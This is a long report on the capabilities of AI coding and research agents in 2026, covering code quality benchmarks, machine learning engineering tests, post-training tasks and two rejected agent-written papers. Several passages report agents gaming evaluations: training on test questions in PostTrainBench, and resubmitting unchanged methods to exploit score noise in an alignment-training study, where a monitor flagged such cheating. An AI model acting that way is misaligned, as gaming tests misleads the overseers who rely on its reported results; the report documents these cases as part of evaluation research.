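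The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as converting data to text and immediately back.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19, respectively.

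These differences are large, but the comparison favours the human programmers in some ways. The researchers based some of the wasteful patterns on code they had seen agents write. They also report that erosion in the agents' code grew five times as fast per checkpoint as it did between sampled versions of the human projects, but a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, so it can change the average far more than a typical edit to a large project. High verbosity isn't always a fault. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate copy of similar code for each family of models.

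Newer models have improved more on repetition than on tangled functions. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 0.16 for verbosity, below the human average, but 0.56 for erosion. This comparison is rough because Snorkel AI now lists more wasteful patterns than the paper did.

The programs that agents wrote for ProgramBench had similar faults. *ProgramBench* reports that the original programs have a median of 50 files, but agents tended to put everything in one file and write longer functions. Their versions were also much shorter than the originals. This can make a program easier to maintain, but some were shorter because they lacked features.

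### Whether a maintainer would accept the work

Maintainers also consider qualities these measures don't cover, such as whether a change fits the project's conventions. In its 2025 test of agents on everyday work, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' own tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of extra work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. But METR's staff weren't the projects' maintainers, who might have judged differently.

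For a larger study published in March, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers to review 296 agent-written changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68% to allow for inconsistent judgement. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

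Poor style was only one reason. Some changes broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed plain errors as well as bad structure. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The changes were also small (the human versions averaged about 17 lines), and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

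Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has results for newer models. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and its instructions read like messages from a colleague. In one task, the agent has to find out why a delay in a database keeps growing until someone restarts the system. The basic solve rate counts solutions that work. The "tasteful" solve rate counts only those that also meet criteria specific to the task, avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's conventions and compare acceptably with an expert's solution.

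| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of working solutions that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

By this measure, Opus 4.8 was a large improvement on Opus 4.7. Later versions produced more working solutions, but the share of working solutions that were tasteful didn't rise further.

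Opus 5.5 had the highest tasteful rate on 25 November, ahead of Astra at 36.8%, but the lead may mean nothing because the two may have solved the same number of tasks. Opus 5.5's percentages are consistent with 35 successes in 89 tasks, and Astra's with 35 in 95. The benchmark excludes runs in which an agent cheated, which could explain the different totals. In July, three models had tied at 34.7% with 33 tasks each, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three.

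#### How reliable the judges are

Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge taste, and the benchmark averages their scores. The standard is lenient, since any score above 2 out of 5 passes. Ehrenberg (2026), the benchmark's lead developer, writes in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that the pair agrees with human experts about as well as the single judge it replaced, and scores the same work more consistently when judging it again. He gives no figures for either claim.

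GPT-5.5's scores on Senior SWE-Bench changed a lot when the benchmark's judges changed. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that the model's basic rate fell from 56.8% in early July to 52.6% three weeks later, while its tasteful rate rose from 15.9% to 29.5%. The share of its working solutions that counted as tasteful doubled, from 28% to 56%. The new judges may not have caused the rise, because Ehrenberg had also added more attempts and changed the set of tasks, and he says the new judges were slightly stricter on average. Whatever the cause, the tasteful rate is too unstable to show what proportion of an agent's work real maintainers would accept.

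### Rewriting instead of maintaining

A program's structure matters less if an agent can replace the whole program whenever it becomes hard to change. Replacing small programs is already cheap. GPT-5.5's complete run on SlopCodeBench cost $296, or about $8 per problem, so rewriting one of these programs with all the requirements known would cost less than an hour of a programmer's time.

Rewriting also suits agents because they can use the old program as a reference and read its source code. Bun's move to Rust shows that this can work with more than half a million lines of code. FastRender also survived a major reorganisation by its agents, though one expert thought its design could never support a real browser engine.

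Snorkel AI says, without giving figures, that even minor changes to an agent's code often require a complete rewrite because extending the code is harder. Rewriting is possible, but a company that has to do it for every minor change will pay far more than one with a well-structured program. Each rewrite can also introduce new faults, as Bun's did even though Bun has far more automatic checks than most companies.

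The new version also has to be better organised than the old one. Bun's rewrite kept the old design, so it doesn't show that agents can do this. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) introduced MiniCode, a benchmark for a closely related skill, in which agents have to combine several specialised programs into one shared library and reduce the total amount of code. Such tasks measure reorganisation better than a port does, because a port can pass all its tests while keeping every flaw in the design.

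### Code that only agents read

In 2025, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that readable code mainly helps people, because good structure and documentation seem useful to anyone working on a large project. It acknowledged that AI systems have better short-term memory than people, remember more facts and work faster, which could make readability less important to them.

SlopCodeBench's results so far favour the reply. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether a program's erosion at one checkpoint predicted its pass rate and cost at the next. The correlation was practically zero for pass rate (-0.02) and only 0.17 for cost. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of -0.21 and 0.50. In Snorkel AI's November table, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort had the most eroded code of all 34 entries and the second-highest strict rate.

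Asking for cleaner code didn't help agents either. Orlanski and colleagues told some agents to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting and other common faults. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of checkpoints it solved by the strict rule also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other OpenAI models also wrote cleaner code without solving more checkpoints by that rule. The instructions mostly made the agents' initial code cleaner, and it usually still deteriorated as they extended it.

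This is reasonable evidence that structure matters little to an agent that can read the whole program before each change. It may matter much more when the program is too large to read in full. On LoLBench's very large systems, agents often missed some of the places they needed to change, and duplicated code adds more places to miss. In the C compiler, new features kept breaking old ones. Both cases are consistent with structure mattering more in large programs, but they don't prove it, because the effect of structure wasn't measured separately from the effect of size.

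Agents also have to use one another's code. Snorkel AI's LibraryDesignBench measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Opus 5.5 had the best pass rate in November, at 48.9%. Testing the same agents on libraries designed by people would show how many of the failures came from poor design.

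## Machine learning engineering with a measured target

Machine learning engineering means building, training and speeding up models to reach a target that somebody else has set, such as a score on a test. It is much like rebuilding a program, because in both the agent writes code, runs it and gets back a number to improve. People disagree about how similar the two are. Greenblatt expects even very strong performance on easy-to-verify tasks to speed up AI companies only moderately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already excels at such work.

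Agents have become extremely good at tasks where an experiment takes minutes and a real improvement is easy to recognise, but they are much less reliable at improving a model that already works fairly well. When Vals AI tested 27 models on a task of the second kind, 20 made no improvement.

### Slower and noisier feedback

An agent with a one-minute test suite can check its program about 10,000 times in a week. If each check is a ten-hour training run, it can do only 16. Renting more machines allows more runs at once, but 10,000 ten-hour runs would take 100,000 hours of computing. At $2.50 an hour for one H100, a processor widely used to train AI models, that would cost $250,000.

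A bad guess that would hardly matter with a one-minute test suite can waste hours when the agent has to train a model to check it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train a small model to write Python functions. The agent started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken about 15 hours. When the command timed out, the agent had less than four hours left. It started again with 20,000 examples, and the final model solved 37.3% of the problems, up from none.

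The results are also noisy. A test suite normally gives the same result twice, but two runs of the same training program usually don't, because the program starts from random numbers and sees its examples in random order. Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a program that are all equally good, and that measurements of the same variant have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will look better than it is by about

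$$1.87 \times 0.5 \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

An agent that keeps the best-scoring variant will report a gain that doesn't exist. It can also miss a real gain, because a variant that really is 0.5 points better than the other 19 will come first less than a quarter of the time. Averaging four runs of each variant would halve the standard deviation and cut the false gain to about 0.5 points. But with ten-hour runs on one machine, this would take more than a month instead of eight days.

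### Making training code faster

Speeding up code avoids most of these problems, since an agent can time a short run within minutes and a large speed-up is easy to distinguish from noise. Anthropic repeats one such test with every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

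The 52-times speed-up means little by itself. Anthropic points out that it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with a person is also incomplete, because it gives the time a researcher needs to reach a 4-times speed-up but not the largest speed-up the researcher could eventually reach. Anthropic chose the task, tested its own models and gives no running time or cost for Claude's attempts. The comparison between models is more convincing, because both started from the same code and noise can't plausibly explain a rise from 3 times to 52.

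Evidence from a public contest, also from early 2026, is less favourable to agents. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100s. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Only four credited an AI agent, each alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate improvements, such as better use of memory. One of the agents did notice that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

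METR doesn't think four records can show whether agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent records set by people were similar. It also doesn't know how much the agents' human partners directed them, how many attempts failed or how much computing the agents used.

The contest's history supports Anthropic's point about incremental work, at least for small models. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate contributions account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold improvement, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. But deeper ideas may matter more at other companies' scale. The contest's best-known invention, a training method called Muon, was later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2, while many small tricks may help only models as small as the contest's.

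### Older tests: competitions and published papers

OpenAI's MLE-bench was for some time the standard test of machine learning engineering. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent works alone for up to 24 hours, and its score is the share of competitions in which its entry would have won a medal against the human entrants. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer could solve 22 of the tasks in under two hours each, while 15 would take more than ten hours each.

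Rank and colleagues cite 2025 research in which agents won medals in up to 47% of the competitions. *MLEvolve* reached 65.3% in June 2026, and *Pro² Agent* (2026) reported 76.0% in November, with 19 gold medals. The November score comes from a single run by the system's own developers, who allowed 48 hours, twice the usual limit. Extra time seems to help. Across three runs of the system described in *ScienceFlow* (2026), agents had won a medal in 35 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end, counting every competition where at least one run won a medal.

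Experience with the same kind of task also helps. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) tested a system on a smaller version of the benchmark with 22 competitions. The system won medals in 9 on its first pass, and in 17 once it could build on skills saved from earlier attempts. The second result may be a fair model of an engineer who learns on the job, but it isn't comparable with a score from an agent that starts fresh.

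Medals are a crude measure of how good an entry is. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition to recognise cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 teams had perfect scores of 1.0. An agent that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the entries but wins no medal. In the same study, one system won twice as many gold medals as another but placed lower on average and more often failed to produce a valid entry. The competitions are also public, so models may have been trained on descriptions of the winning methods. Scores on MLE-bench can still rise, but a difference of a few points between two systems is now weak evidence of which is the better engineer.

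Two other early benchmarks covered work closer to AI research. RE-Bench (2024) contains open-ended machine learning tasks that human experts also attempted. METR included them in its time-horizon suite as tasks of about eight hours. The best models' horizons passed that length in early 2026, so these tasks are probably now too short to distinguish between those models. PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can replicate published AI papers.

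Replication is much easier when the original code is available. On CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. PaperBench requires the agent to write the code itself, so success on CORE-Bench doesn't carry over to it. Some newer tests also withhold the paper's main idea. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) provides the data, scoring code and earlier methods from five well-received papers but leaves out each paper's own method, and the agent has to devise one that beats the earlier methods.

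### Vals AI's four research tasks

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) is a newer test of work on language models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI systems that build better AI systems. The index began with five tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on 4 September with 35.03%. The 15 October version has four tasks, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

The first two tasks measure success in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of text. Lower is better. All 27 models ran at their highest effort setting, each in an off-the-shelf scaffold.

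| Task | Limits | Starting point | Reference | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 24 hours, one H100 | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.2435, an existing compressor | 1.2505, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Improve a program that trains a small language model | 24 hours, one H100 | 1.3699 bits per byte | 0.85, a model published in 2019 | 0.8232, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Improve the scaffold of an AI judge that grades web applications | 12 hours, no GPU | 50% agreement | 93.6%, the best agreement between two people | 81.46%, GPT-6 Sol |
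| Train a model further to answer financial questions | 30 hours, 16 GPUs | 35.38% | 59.42%, Muse Spark 1.2 | 44.53%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Vals AI converts each model's four results to a scale on which 0 is the starting point, 0.5 is the reference and 1 is the theoretical best, then averages them. Claude Fable 5.2 averages about 0.38 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.37. Each model had one run per task, so this difference doesn't show which is better.

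Agents did best at compression and language-model training. A compressor gives the same output every time, and an agent can test an idea on a small part of the file before running it on all 100 MB. Some agents ran hundreds of these tests. In language-model training, each submission trained for only 30 minutes in the final check, so an agent could try its ideas at full length nearly 50 times in its one day.

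More experiments didn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials of language-model training and finished behind most models, while Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and came fourth. GPT-6 Astra ran only one full-length trial of the configuration it finally chose, so luck could have raised its score. The human reference should be easier to beat in 2026 than in 2019, because the best agents combined techniques that other people had published, several of them after 2019. Vals AI also notes that the test conditions don't match those of the original paper.

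Noise was a bigger problem in the judge task. Qwen 3.8 Max found that identical scaffolds could get noticeably different scores, so it began submitting unchanged copies alongside its new versions to see how much of any gain was luck. In the final evaluation, the same Qwen scaffold scored 73.17%, 74.63% and 70.73%. The six best models on this task scored within about three points of one another, and Claude Opus 4.5 beat the much newer Claude Opus 5.

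The ranking also depends on the time limit. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam*, which describes the company's own benchmark for long machine learning problems, reports that different models do better at different time limits. Companies also sometimes restrict outside testing of their models. The trade publication R&D World reported that one group of evaluators had to leave out part of its testing of Claude Fable 5, which has deliberate limits on advanced AI research. In Vals AI's compression and language-model tasks, the entries for Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are identical, including the cost, so Opus 4.8 probably did the work for both.

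### Training a model further

Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. Most of the 27 models in Vals AI's index would have done at least as well on this task by submitting, unchanged, the model they started with, which scored 35.38%. Seven scored higher, two got exactly that score, and 18 scored lower, though some of these were within a point or two. GPT-5.5 scored 1.50% in a run that cost $2,411.

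Agents had only 27 sample questions for practice. If each question counted as right or wrong, a model with a true score of 35% could easily get 26% or 44% on a sample of that size. An agent that relied on the samples alone could throw away a good version or keep a bad one. Some agents relied on even weaker evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, chose its final version by whether it completed simulated tasks, which it could do without giving correct financial answers. The submission scored 3.54%.

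The better runs found a specific fault or rejected an unproven gain. Claude Opus 5 found that the original model left out required information in about 84% of its early lookups. It wrote training examples to fix this, cut the error rate to 35% in a first trial, and scored 42.20% at the end. Fable 5.1 trained two new versions of the model but rejected both because neither gave better answers. It submitted the original model with better instructions and scored 39.99%, so none of its gain came from training.

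PostTrainBench starts at an earlier stage of training, with raw models, so more easy gains are available. It pairs four small models with seven tests, including mathematics, programming, creative writing and calling other software. For each pairing of model and test, the agent has ten hours on one H100, internet access and a free choice of method. In March 2026, the leading agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, up from 7.5% for the raw models. The developers' own trained versions of these models scored 51.1%.

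Much of that gain may have come from teaching the models the right answer format. With no further training, the raw models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Results also varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation on the software-calling test was 17.8 points for Opus 4.6 and 40.8 points for GPT-5.2.

Agents could train a model to beat its developer's own version on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89% on the software-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's version, though Google had to make its version good at everything else too. The same agent repeatedly broke the rules on that test by training on the test questions, which were stored under the label "train". When their AI judge flagged a run, Rank and colleagues gave that run the raw model's score, but the judge can miss violations. Opus 4.6 was the best agent and the one flagged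 most often, in 12 of 84 runs.

By November, agents had apparently come much closer to the developers' versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tested several agents on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B.

| Qwen3-4B | All seven tests | Software calling | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 4.52% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.77% | 47.00% | 37.19% |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.48% | 93.50% | 13.57% |
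| Developer's version | 44.81% | 84.00% | 49.20% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the raw model and the developer's version, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 in March. The March figure covers all four models, so the true improvement could be smaller or larger. The work that produced these scores also presents a new scaffold and compares it with the other agents. This scaffold is one of several attempts to give the agent's work more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) mentions others, including one that organises different ways of preparing the data as branches of a tree.

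In Vals AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol left its model slightly worse than it had started, at 33.83%. The tasks differ in size, subject and time limit, but the models' starting points probably explain much of the difference in results. A raw model that can't format an answer has obvious faults to fix. Vals AI's model could already use tools and answer about a third of the questions, so the agent had to find its remaining faults and then confirm that the training had helped.

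### Ten alignment failures

An alignment failure is a model's tendency to behave in ways its developers don't want, such as deceiving people or giving in to a user's false belief. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten such tendencies by post-training small models. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellowship programme.

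Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and read one another's results on a forum. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program that scored it on three to five tests. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's general ability.

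For each test, the score starts with *c*, the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares:

$$\text{score} = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 40%, 20% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 20%. If it closes none of the gap on one test, it scores zero, however well it does on the others. An agent therefore can't succeed by training the model for a single test.

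The agents improved the score on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on another test the agents didn't know about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. These results are better evidence than a high score on the agents' own tests, which could be partly luck.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents could revise their methods after every score. The score of the agents' best method is also the highest of about 150 noisy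 scores, so it is too high for the same reason as the best of 20 equal variants. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without reducing the model's general ability, though people might have fixed this with a second attempt.

The total costs were closer than the hourly rates. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, while an agent's model use cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding GPUs, and one person's idea cost up to $1,200.

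The agents also scored about the same in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs in which they chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. People had also chosen the failures and the tests that gave the agents a target.

Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better result. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. One agent described it as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts became a reported result, though one lucky repeat reached the top three for its failure.

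In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours scored 65% for alignment in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. That attempt used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than published training methods usually need. The score covers only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, so the released model may be better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

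Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after a model has worked on something for days. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because a training run took 30 minutes and the test was ready-made, but just measuring one of these failures could take many long runs.

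## From machine learning engineering to unsupervised research

AI developers don't always have ready-made tests like those in the alignment experiment, and they have to decide what is worth trying and whether a result means anything. Engineering results alone therefore can't show how close agents are to developing AI by themselves.

The debate often treats four claims as one: that agents write the code for AI research, carry out experiments defined by someone else, lead research from a question to a conclusion, and choose which questions to study. AI companies' own figures are fairly good evidence that agents write much of the code and carry out many defined experiments, usually with some human help. The evidence that agents can lead research is mixed, with a demanding outside test ending in two rejected papers, and people still choose which questions to study.

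### Writing the code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because it counts only lines that can be traced to Claude, the tracing has gaps, and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

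The figure measures who typed the code, not who decided what it should do. If an engineer describes a change, rejects two of Claude's attempts and accepts the third, every line still counts as Claude's.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

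### Carrying out a defined experiment

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task its researchers gave to agents, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help, at least among those whose outcome OpenAI could determine. The intervention figure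 doesn't distinguish trivial reminders from corrections that rescued the whole task.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, however, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), though he and OpenAI may be describing different measures. Either a flat or a rising success rate would be hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The rate can stay flat while ability rises if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve. It can also rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers may learn to avoid tasks that agents are bad at.

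OpenAI's figures on use are less ambiguous, though they measure effort rather than progress. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. In May, they were still working less in total than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing capacity had grown a lot over the same period.

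Agents seem to have taken over the job of helping researchers with broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams set up office hours for this, but fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. This is an anecdote, but it is easier to connect to real work than a token count.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research and development Claude does with less supervision. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduced an index based on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, from AL0 to AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the main results for August 2026. The table's shares for AL3 and the lowest levels follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

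| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works with no person involved | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | About 64% or more |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

The share at AL4 rose very fast from below 1% in February, but "leads" means less here than it would for a human scientist, who would normally have some say in choosing the project. A person still gives Claude the task and watches over the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, only at AL5 would an AI system find a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

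Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. A model might rate another version of itself too highly, and a researcher who fixed Claude's mistake may have left no message about it. Even if Claude led a quarter of the work, it may not have produced a quarter of the progress, since researchers probably let it lead on the tasks where it is most reliable.

Anthropic's strongest example of Claude leading research is an April 2026 project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed and designed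 every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project. Others would say the task had a fixed target, because the agents could submit an idea and get a score back. Most research questions have no such score, and a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer.

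### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that had no ready-made score. Each agent was given the central question from one of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had to answer the question and write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the results online or learned them in training.

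One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. A model trained on one hospital's records, for example, may make bad predictions about another hospital's patients.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget, and full internet access. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing system folder and fixed it. People repaired a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they didn't help with the experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents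 to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers were bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on changing data scored 1.

Both sets of authors found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to what they had first tried themselves. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them when the results were poor. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so a careful researcher would have repeated it with more or better data before dropping a promising idea.

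The agent working on changing data considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The failure of six methods is little evidence that the methods the agent never tried would also fail.

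The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some encouraging results. It had chosen a small set of character traits itself, mostly about writing style, which made the method look better than a harder set might have. Later, a test of a rival method with the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, said that the agent's ideas "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

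Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read. A conference would have rejected them without review because the text ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit that the agents had been told about.

These failures occurred even though the agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, although they needed new experiments to address the criticism. They could have run these experiments, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

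Both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected anything. A reviewer that recognises bad research could help AI companies train agents to do better research.

They repeated the task on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent found a more realistic dataset but made no new contribution and had many of the same problems. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It had spent most of the money by the time it began testing its chosen solution at a larger scale.

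#### How much the rejections show

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the results. The original authors had spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power. And the agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that six days hadn't been enough.

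These are good reasons not to generalise too far, but they probably don't explain the two rejections. Both papers had obvious faults that the AI reviewers also noticed, and the agents didn't use the resources they had. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the work with some of them.

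The rejections are also compatible with Anthropic's 26%. At AL4, a person supervises the work, but nobody with expertise in the subject guided these agents between the question and the finished draft. A supervisor who checked in after the first day could have told the agent to try a larger dataset, which might have changed the paper. Many tasks at an AI company are also much narrower than a conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving results on a known measure. If it is mostly the latter, agents could speed up AI development a lot even if they remain poor at open-ended research.

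### Choosing what to research

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the question, so they didn't test whether agents can choose a good one. Anthropic has tested a smaller choice, which step to take next. It picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem went off in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's own next step.

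Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the person made a poor decision. On another 127 moments when the person's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20%. Even if half of all decisions were poor, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win only about 42% overall. The improvement between models is more informative than the win rates themselves, although Claude also judged the comparisons.

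Picking the next step in someone else's project is still far from deciding what a company should study. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of it in August. This is weaker evidence, because a single paragraph of planning can determine the purpose of a million tokens of code.

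### Why ten times faster can mean less than twice as fast

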